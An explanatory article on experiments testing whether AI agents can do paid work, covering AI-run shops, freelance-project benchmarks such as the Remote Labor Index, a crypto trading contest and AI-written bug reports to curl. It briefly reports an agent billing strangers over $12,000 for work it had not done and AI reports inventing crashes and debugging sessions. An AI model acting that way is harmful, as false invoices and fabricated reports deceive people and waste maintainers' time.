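# Can AI agents do paid work? Field experiments and what they show

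## What these experiments are and what they are meant to test

On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, a language model made by Anthropic, began selling funeral programs from a website. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, had set it up with a US bank account, a debit card and $1,000 to start, and told it to make a profit. After 77 hours the shop had made two sales and lost $503. It was one of fifteen such shops in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and all fifteen lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

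Since 2023, researchers, small companies and AI laboratories have run experiments in which they give a language model real money, real customers or a project for which a client once paid a person, and record whether anyone got something worth paying for. Most of the people running these experiments do not expect large profits. Axel Backlund, who co-founded Andon Labs, complains of "a lack of measuring A.I." in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). His partner Lukas Petersson considers the failures useful because they indicate how far off a fully automated company is.

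An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a code environment, email or a bank account. The model only produces text, so it relies on software called the scaffold to act. The model writes a request to open a page or send a payment, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. The scaffold also supplies the model's memory, instructions and time limit, and changing it can greatly affect results. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The model scored 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard set-up, which erases that reasoning after every move. Elicitation is the effort researchers put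 into tools, instructions and time so that a model shows what it can do. When they put in too little (under-elicitation), a low score may reflect the tester's set-up more than the model's ability.

In a field evaluation, the agent's work involves real customers, money or employers, so the tester does not fix the outcome. When an agent runs a web shop, for example, the results depend on who clicks on the advertisement, and there is no answer key as there is in an ordinary benchmark.

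### Four kinds of test

Tests that use expert-written tasks are the least like real paid work. Professionals write assignments like those in their own jobs, and graders score what the model hands in. For OpenAI's GDPval, experts in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. These tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Expert graders compare the model's work with a person's, and the main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's output as good as or better than the person's. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and uses a language model to check each answer against a list of required facts. Such tests control the brief, the files and the grading standard, but they have no real customer. They also leave out conversation. Brand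 and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the agent gets one fixed prompt and hands in one set of files, whereas a person at work would ask what the client meant.

A replayed project starts from a job that a client paid a professional to do. The tester gives an AI the same brief and input files, and people compare its deliverable with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the AI's deliverable at least as good. The main example is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from 240 freelance projects. The method lets the tester control the brief, and the original payment shows what the work was worth to a client. However, that client doesn't judge the AI's deliverable. Raters do, with instructions to think like a reasonable client.

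Simulated businesses are software models of a company or market in which an agent earns and loses imaginary money. They have no real buyers, so it is debatable whether they are closer to the real world than replayed projects are. The argument that they are closer is that the agent has to live with its own earlier decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. Its score is the average of five such years. *Business Arena* (2026) simulates a cross-border wholesale shop, with products, prices and delivery times from real Alibaba.com listings. It gives practical reasons for using a simulation, since nobody can undo a real loss or keep a real market unchanged while models trade in it one after another. A simulation allows researchers to control the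 market and repeat runs, but it leaves out whatever its programmers did not think of. It may also reward an agent for finding a quirk of the software that no real market would have.

Testers lose most of this control when agents do live work with real money. Andon Labs handed an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a smaller trial, where seven models had $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and took in no revenue. Testers still set the starting sum, the tools and the rules, but they cannot repeat a trial under the same conditions, because no second model can meet the same customers in the same week. These trials can also do real damage. One of the seven agents billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs had to void the invoices.

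### The thresholds behind the tests

Much of the interest in economic value goes back to OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) highlighted the same phrase at the time. According to Business Standard, the definition requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing each action. OpenAI did not say how to measure either requirement. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, who decides that a machine has outperformed a person, or how much supervision is too much. The tests differ in which requirement they emphasize. GDPval covers a wide range of work through one-off tasks from 44 occupations,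 while a live web shop tests whether an agent can keep a single business running for days.

OpenAI has not settled these points since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI. On September 3, 2026, the company presented GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026). The newsletter techtrenches.dev objected that the launch materials had no score for GDPval, the OpenAI test closest to the charter's wording. It conceded that the missing score proves nothing either way, and that even a high score on one-shot tasks would not show that a system can do a whole job for months. The newsletter also noted a cruder standard in OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

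Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. He wanted to replace Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Chatbots could already write fluently, and Suleyman argued that fluent writing did not show whether they could plan. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI in his test must think of a product, plan how to sell it online, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, the AI has "a few months" to do this on Amazon. Suleyman expected an AI to succeed with a few minor human interventions within about a year, and with none in three to five years, or between 2026 and 2028 counting from the book's publication.

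The test has a clear advantage in that anyone can check the result on a bank statement. But it is an odd measure of human-level ability. Few human merchants multiply their capital by ten in a few months, so a machine that failed might still trade as well as most people, and a single pass might come from a lucky choice of product. The test also measures only what the seller gained, not whether the buyers got anything worth having.

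On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann described an "economic Turing test", which he said he had not invented (*Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025). An employer contracts an agent to do a particular job for one or three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann extends the test to the whole economy by imagining a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods statisticians use to measure inflation. Each job is weighted by money, which most naturally means that an occupation with twice the total pay counts twice as much. Once agents pass for about half of the basket by weight, he would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived, although he adds that the exact threshold matters little.

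A trial of one to three months would include most of what one-shot tasks leave out, such as changed instructions, corrections and colleagues' deadlines. The employer, unlike a grader, also has money at stake. If the employer must not know that the worker is a machine, the agent has to pass as a person on video calls and payroll forms, so the trial also measures how well it can disguise itself. An employer who does know may turn down a good agent, or hire a mediocre one because it is cheap.

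### HustleGPT

The first attempt that drew a large audience predates Suleyman's book. On March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a brand designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model it was HustleGPT, "an entrepreneurial AI". Mollman (2023) quotes the whole prompt in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*. The model had $100 to turn into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without breaking the law. Fall would do everything it told him to, except manual labor, and update it on the balance.

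GPT-4 proposed a website that would earn commissions by recommending eco-friendly products. Fall bought the domain for $8.16 and hosting for $29, and on the model's instructions put $40 into advertising. He also posted each step on Twitter, where his following grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 within weeks, and the money came from this publicity. The Decoder reported that he ended the first day with more than $1,300, after investors came forward and he sold advertising space on his Twitter account. The website was still mostly placeholder text, with no products to buy. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, Fall claimed about $7,800 in investments after four days and $130 in revenue from the site after a week. On April 12 he gave his other work priority over the project, and the site stayed unfinished, with a single blog post.

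HustleGPT was hardly an agent by the definition above, because GPT-4 wrote suggestions and Fall did the browsing, spending and other work needed to carry them out. By Fall's own figures, investors put in sixty times what the website earned, and they were backing an experiment with a large audience.

### Three questions for every test

The questions to ask about these experiments are whether anyone wanted the output, who did the work, and what success or failure shows. HustleGPT does badly on all three, and better-designed tests also have trouble with them.

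When a stranger spends their own money on something, that is good evidence that they wanted it, provided the seller was honest. If one of the people the Bottleneck Labs agent billed had simply paid, the invoice would have counted as revenue. When there is no sale, experiments have to rely on a grader's preference instead, and a grader doesn't have to use the work. Someone who does use it has to spend time and money checking whether it is good enough. Brand and Burnham expect this checking to take up more of people's working time as AI does more of the execution.

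Headlines that credit "an AI" with running a business can obscure the work people do. An intervention is any human act during a run that helps, corrects or stops the agent, and some set-ups depend on interventions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon's staff may help with ordering and restocking on request, for a fee. The fee puts that labor in the accounts, whereas HustleGPT's reported expenses include nothing for Fall's time.

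A loss can come from a weak model, a poor scaffold, a bad line of business or three slow days, and one run is seldom enough to tell these apart. Good results call for the same suspicion. The model that came first in Andon Labs' December contest had sold nothing, and won because it lost the least. Results also depend heavily on which costs the tester counts. Bottleneck Labs' agents spent about $360 on real-world transactions, while inference (running the models) cost around $2,800. With inference costs that high, an agent could break even on its transactions and still lose its owner a good deal of money.

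## Which outputs count as valuable

Suppose an agent designs a logo. A professional designer likes it, the client accepts it, and a person would have charged $200 for it, but the agent's owner loses money on the job. Testers differ in which of these facts they use to measure value, so two testers can disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

### Approval, acceptance and past prices

Testers can collect expert approval for almost any kind of work without finding a buyer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), expert graders compared unlabeled deliverables, spending over an hour on the average comparison. Such graders notice faults that a customer outside the field would miss, but they also disagree with one another. *GDPval* reports 71% agreement between human graders.

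A ranking also doesn't show whether the work is usable. The GDPval team asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a person's. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker, though about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A client in a hurry might have been content with much of the losing work. Conversely, a good-looking document with one wrong figure can win. Brand and Burnham point out that the published methods don't explain how graders are meant to think like a paying customer and look past superficial features.

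*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the Remote Labor Index uses 40 judges in place of clients. These judges have to guess what a deliverable is for, whereas a client who accepts one knows. But people also accept work whose faults they have not noticed. Jones cites a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. Forty percent said that in the past month they had received poor AI-generated work, which the sender had presumably considered finished, and that they or a colleague then had to redo it.

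The price a client paid a person for a job is stronger evidence that someone wanted it done. Clients paid about $600 on average for the projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks have no such price, so OpenAI estimated their value by multiplying the hours an expert needs by the median hourly wage in the occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of economic output per unit of energy, values AI work the same way. This method measures the cost of labor, so it would give a useless report and a useful one the same value if they took equally long to write.

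Past prices also come from a market where freelancers competed only with other freelancers. If a model can produce the same animation for $5, clients will stop paying $600 for it, even though it is just as useful to them, so the old price overstates what an agent's owner can earn. That price may also have covered revisions and a person to hold responsible, which the AI's deliverable doesn't include.

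### Revenue, profit and harm

Revenue alone shows little except that somebody paid. An agent can have high revenue and still lose money, for example by selling $10 gift cards for $9. Revenue also includes money from people who were misled, such as anyone who pays a false invoice.

Measuring profit solves the gift card problem because it subtracts costs, but testers often leave out the cost of inference and of the hours people spend checking the agent's work. An owner needs to know the profit after both costs to decide whether to keep the agent running.

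Even a complete set of accounts shows only the owner's gains and losses. Net benefit also counts what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, and subtracts losses to people who never agreed to take part, such as those who have to delete the agent's spam. Of these measures, it comes closest to measuring whether the agent produced anything worth having, but it is the only one that nobody can read off a grading sheet or a bank statement. Someone has to estimate what an hour of a stranger's wasted time is worth, and that estimate can determine whether the result is a gain or a loss.

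### Expected value per attempt

An owner who sends an agent after paid jobs doesn't know in advance which deliverables clients will accept. If a client pays only for accepted work, and the owner checks every output before sending it, the average result of one attempt is:

expected value = (acceptance probability × price) − inference cost − checking cost

In an invented example, a job pays $200, inference costs $40, checking costs $75, and clients accept 16% of the deliverables. On average, an attempt brings in $32 and costs $115, so the owner loses $83 per attempt. The owner would break even at an acceptance rate of 57.5%, which is the total cost divided by the price (115/200).

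If an automatic test reduces the checking cost to $4, the break-even acceptance rate falls to 44/200, or 22%. An agent with a 16% acceptance rate still loses $12 per attempt, but a modest improvement would make it profitable. Cheaper inference would help much less, because with checking at $75, even a model that cost nothing to run would need an acceptance rate of 37.5% to break even.

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured costs. They imagined an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. A person's work cost $361 per task on average, and reviewing a model's output cost $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the person before counting review and redone work, but only 1.18 times cheaper after.

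The formula gives the same answer if the price is replaced with the $361 of labor saved. Graders preferred GPT-5's output 39% of the time, so an attempt saved $141 of labor on average. Subtracting $86 for review and less than a dollar for inference leaves about $54. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of its comparisons and saved about $45 of labor for the same $86 of review, so the expert would have done better without it. Brand and Burnham reported a 60% win rate for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. At that rate, and with the same review cost, the saving before inference would be about $130.

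The calculation makes the models look worse than it should because it includes the cost of reviewing their work but not the cost of reviewing a person's. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the models look better.

Review also limits how much time a better model can save. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from these figures that if someone reviewed every output, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if all the outputs were perfect.

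The formula can overstate the benefit of checking less, which is the obvious way around this limit. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, approves of it and finishes in six minutes. If the client accepts both briefs, the second analyst appears more productive, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later. A fuller formula would also subtract the chance that an error gets through multiplied by the damage it does.

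Since that damage varies so much between jobs, Lijo proposes reporting how large it must be to cancel the benefit. This "break-even defect cost" is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks has a break-even cost of 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. If an error takes more than ten hours to fix, the tool wastes time overall.

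Lijo also calculates when it makes sense to skip checking. In his model, checking saves time only if the AI's error rate is higher than *k*/(*c* − *r*), where *k* is the average time needed to find an existing error, *c* is the time lost if the error gets through, and *r* is the time needed to repair it. If *k* is 5 minutes, *c* is 600 and *r* is 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below this threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. The model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that a checker's chance of finding it stays constant from minute to minute, so the exact numbers are only illustrative, but they give a sense of how much checking an owner has to do before it is safe to stop.

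*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* predicts that many owners will stop checking their agents' output. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person check it falls more slowly, so companies have a reason to use unchecked output and let the risks build up.

### Alpha Arena and profit without a product

In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on the exchange Hyperliquid. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest, Alpha Arena, as a test of whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Every few minutes the software sent each model market data and its current position, and the model replied with a decision to buy, sell or hold, without human intervention.

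The contest lasted 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. DeepSeek gained just under 5%, and the four American models all lost heavily. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted closing balances ranging from $12,231 for Qwen to $4,126 for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $5,799 (ForkLog, 2025). Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%. By Azhang's figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

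The ranking depended heavily on the day the contest ended. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that after nine days DeepSeek had $22,031, a gain of 120%, and Qwen was up 80%. DeepSeek then lost almost all of its gain. In the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025), a skeptic simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of these random traders did as well as the best model did at its mid-contest peak.

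The best performer in a contest will often be a lucky one, and having six entrants makes this even more likely. If six random traders each have a 10% chance of such a result, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets it is 47%. The models traded the same coins at the same time, so their results were not independent and the true figure is probably lower.

A second season ended in December 2025 with a different ranking. ForkLog (2025) reported that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and that GPT-5.1, the successor to the model that had come last, finished second. Grok made money in all four competitions, which is better evidence of skill than one good result. But all four ran during the same two weeks, so a single market movement could have helped Grok in each of them. Jim Moran, who writes about investment data, considers most public trading contests too short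 and noisy for firm conclusions, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Azhang told the same outlet that just giving a language model money to trade is not yet a realistic product.

Even if Qwen was a skilled trader, its $2,231 profit would not show that it had produced anything. Hyperliquid's main product is the perpetual future, a contract whose payout depends on the price of a coin. For every trader who bets on a rise, another bets on a fall, and before fees one side gains exactly what the other loses. A trader who wins $200 this way has only taken it from another trader, whereas a client who pays a designer $200 gets a logo in return.

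Trading can benefit others. A company that wants protection against a falling price needs someone to take the other side of the contract, and well-informed trades can move a price closer to what an asset is worth. But the trader's profit does not measure these benefits, because an agent could lose money while providing a useful service to other traders, or make a large profit from people who misread a chart.

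### The curl bug bounty

People who lose money to a trading agent chose to trade, but the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had much less choice about the AI-written reports they received. Daniel Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else, so the maintainers can't risk overlooking a real security flaw.

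From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who report security flaws privately. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, paid by an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed a flood of AI "slop", along with human reporters whom AI had misled and others who exaggerated trivial findings. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, debunks one such report. The function it blamed did not exist, and the crash and debugging session offered as proof were made up. Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to submit invented flaws.

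The expected-value formula helps to explain the flood of reports. Rewards averaged roughly $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 5% chance of being confirmed was worth about $57 to its sender. An AI can write one for much less, and the sender can leave the checking to curl's maintainers, who have to do it. Someone could therefore have made money by sending twenty reports of which nineteen were false, while the maintainers spent their time disproving those nineteen.

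In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, the platform that had hosted its bounty, but still offered no rewards. By April, a growing number of good reports had replaced the worthless ones, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Stenberg attributed this mainly to better AI tools. In October he wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months, all made with some use of AI and typically accurate (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). The October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

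The accurate reports were useful but exhausting to handle. More than one arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025, and each took hours or days to assess. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to recover. Some of the work was repetition, because several people run similar tools and find the same flaw. A second report of a flaw is worth almost nothing to the maintainers, even if it is as well written as the first.

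A correct bug report can take more attention than the fix is worth. In November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all and one as completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. So 11% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and 91% described a real problem of some kind. Users had generally never run into these problems, and eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg (2026) described the episode in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He is willing to reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

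Invalid reports were still a problem for other programs. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026, because the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had been paying for such reports and curl no longer was, so rewards may explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. HackerOne had already paused the Internet Bug Bounty in the spring, and Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) attributes the pause to AI generating reports faster than the recipients could process and fix them.

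In 2025, an AI built by the security company XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The AI found the flaws by itself, and XBOW's staff reviewed each report before sending it. According to XBOW's own account, *The Road to Top 1*, it submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The recipients had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303. They marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as merely informative, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. A co-founder of HackerOne told CyberScoop that XBOW's findings were mostly of low to medium severity, and that its output resembled that of hunters who earn a living from many small bugs.

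XBOW limited its false reports with automatic checks it calls validators. If the AI claimed that a website would run an attacker's script, for example, a validator opened the site in a browser and checked whether the script ran. This is a real case of the $4 check in the invented example, and here the seller paid for it.

XBOW does not disclose how much it earned, and most of the acknowledged reports went to disclosure programs, which usually pay nothing. As an example of what bounties pay, the security company Sophos has rewarded 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its own program since 2017, with a total of $599,695. That is 19% of submissions, with an average reward of about $447. The figures cover both human and AI-assisted reports, and they show that a low acceptance rate is normal for bug bounties. An AI whose reports fail four times out of five may be doing no worse than the people it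 competes with, provided each failed report is easy for the recipient to dismiss.

### Buying out of curiosity

Bounty programs pay for a flaw no matter who finds it, but customers of an AI-run shop may buy something because an AI is selling it. For example, someone might read a news article about an AI that sells funeral programs and order one as a souvenir. The sale would be real and nobody would have been deceived, but it would not be evidence that bereaved families want the product. Donors' motives can be unclear too. When agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, raise money for charity, a donor may care about the cause, enjoy watching the agents, or both.

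Curiosity is also weak evidence because it wears off. The first shop with an AI manager gets press coverage, but the hundredth probably won't, so the first shop's sales are a poor forecast of the hundredth's. The attention may also depend on somebody other than the agent, as it did with HustleGPT and Fall's Twitter following.

The reply is that people do pay for novelty. They buy tickets to magic shows and souvenirs they will never use, and economists count those sales even if the buyers were only curious. If a customer happily pays $20 for a mug because an AI designed it, the mug is worth at least $20 to them, and excluding the sale would mean overruling their judgment of what they enjoy.

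This is right about the sale, which belongs in the revenue and in any estimate of net benefit. But we still can't infer the agent's ability from the sale. The customer bought a mug with a story behind it, and the story would have been just as good if the agent had chosen the design badly, or sometimes better, since people also enjoy watching an AI fail.

A tester can try to separate the two motives by looking at repeat orders, since the novelty is smaller the second time, or by comparing customers who arrive from news coverage with customers who were searching for the product. The cleanest test would be to sell the same goods at the same price in two shops and advertise the AI manager in only one. But the other shop's customers wouldn't know they were dealing with a machine, and some might reasonably object.

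## Paid freelance projects given to AI a second time

A human freelancer sold each replayed project before any AI was involved, so the client can't have bought the work out of curiosity about AI. The hard part is deciding whether the client would have accepted the AI's version.

### SWE-Lancer

In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a collection of more than 1,400 software tasks from the freelance platform Upwork, with payouts of $1 million in total. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of task. In the engineering tasks, a model writes code for anything from a $50 bug fix to a $32,000 feature. End-to-end tests, which run the finished program roughly as a user would, check that it behaves correctly. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. In the managerial tasks, the model reads competing proposals for solving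 a technical problem and picks one. It gets credit if the engineering manager on the original job made the same choice.

A model is credited with the original price of each task it gets right, but no client pays for its work, because a freelancer fixed the bug and was paid before the model saw the task. A client might also judge the work differently from a test, rejecting working code because their own engineers can't maintain it, or accepting code with a small fault after asking for one more change.

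Earnings on the managerial tasks are even less like money from a real sale. The model earns nothing for choosing a proposal the manager turned down, even if that proposal was also good. It can also earn money by luck. If every task offered four proposals, picking at random would earn about a quarter of the money.

The models OpenAI tested at launch failed most of the tasks. In July 2025 the company removed the need for an internet connection, which had been a primary source of variation in the models' results, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

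A later benchmark, *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), is modeled on SWE-Lancer and has more than 1,100 freelance-style programming tasks, but its prices are estimates. It gives an average price of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, although 1,100 tasks at $306 would come to only about $340,000. Estimated prices can still give larger tasks more weight, but they aren't evidence that anyone paid for the work.

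### How the Remote Labor Index works

Most freelance work has no automatic test, because no program can reliably determine whether a logo or an animation is good enough to pay for. The Remote Labor Index covers this kind of work and has people judge it.

To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's list of 64 categories of work, dropped those that didn't suit a standardized test, and advertised for freelancers in each of the rest. They recruited 358 people, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought 550 samples of their past work for $15 to $200 each, or $41 on average. Several rounds of review reduced these to 240 by removing unsuitable projects, such as those that required contact with another person or used file formats that the judges' software couldn't display.

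Not all of these were ordinary client jobs. The team found 33 online and asked their creators for permission, working hours and a price, and it commissioned a few others itself. Most prices are what a freelancer remembers earning, but some are a professional's estimate of what it would cost to recreate the work.

Each project package holds the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable, along with the price and the hours worked where the team could get them. The team replaced company names and logos with invented ones and made sure the brief and files contained everything necessary. Having complete information makes the projects easier than the originals in one respect, since a real client often leaves something out and the freelancer has to notice. At launch, the agents had instructions not to ask questions.

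The exclusions affect the scores in both directions. The researchers left out physical work, such as local photography, work that depends on talking to clients or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Agents would probably struggle with much of this. But the researchers also left out content writing and related categories, which would have been a poor test because AI could already do many of those projects. The automation rate is therefore not very informative for a freelancer who mainly writes marketing copy. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories and leans heavily toward video, 3D modeling, graphic design and audio.

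To keep the projects out of models' training data, the team published only ten of them and kept 230 private.

### Three example projects

In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The client also wanted photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Scale AI described an early attempt at what appears to be the same job. The agent ignored the supplied picture and submitted two AI-generated images, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows an attempt by Claude Fable 5, a model tested in mid-2026. Its ring is far better, but the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded, and a client would still not accept it.

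One architecture project comes with a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements. The client wants a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture might have approved the job, and the builder would have discovered the problem later.

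Agents had more success with a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The ads had to include supplied photos of food, playful seasonal decoration, and text announcing a 20% discount with a coupon code. An agent from the Chinese company Manus completed this job at launch. An image generator can do most of this job, and anyone can see at a glance whether the text is right.

### How people judge the work

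A judge reads the brief and looks through the professional's deliverable, then examines the AI's. The judge rejects the AI's work, accepts it as equally good, or rates it as better, and gives a written reason. The standard is whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. If the professional left out something minor, judges allow the AI to leave it out too. Three people judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides.

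The team had first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges had up to 20 minutes per comparison and took 11.4 on average, compared with over an hour for GDPval's graders. They were this quick because most of the early work had obvious faults, and they were told to stop as soon as they found a fatal one. Unlike GDPval's graders, they knew which deliverable was the AI's. Their training also covered typical AI mistakes. This helps them catch faults a client would care about, but may also make them stricter with the AI than with the professional.

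Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judges can recognize good work, because almost all the deliverables failed. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. When judges compared two AI deliverables and could prefer either or call it a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random answers, although they seldom preferred different deliverables.

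The team's audits are better evidence. The team rechecked every deliverable that the judges had accepted, and two of the authors repeated the comparison for 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongly rejected work. The authors calculate that, with a sample of 50, the rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If it had been that high, the best agent's true automation rate at launch would have been around 8% instead of the reported 2.5%, though the audit gives no particular reason to expect so many errors.

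A harder problem is that nobody knows how a second human freelancer would score. The original professional's work always passes, because the team removed projects where it didn't satisfy the brief. Freelancers also chose which past jobs to sell, and presumably few chose their worst. Another competent designer, given the same brief and no chance to ask questions, would sometimes produce something the judges liked less. An automation rate of 100% is therefore a higher standard than ordinary freelance work meets, and a 40% rate doesn't mean an agent is 40% as reliable as a typical freelancer.

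### From six projects to ninety-nine

Six AI systems took part at launch in October 2025, and the best, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika said in Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) that things could look very different in five years. About one year later, on November 10, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

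| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 (Argon) | 17.1% | 41 |
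| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, states that only the 230 private projects count, but the published scores fit a total of 240. For example, six successes out of 240 is exactly 2.5%, a percentage that no whole number of successes out of 230 gives.

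The launch ranking meant little, because Manus beat GPT-5 by only two projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 5%. The same calculation for Fable 5.2 gives about 35% to 48%, so its lead over the other models is far too large to be due to which projects the team happened to buy.

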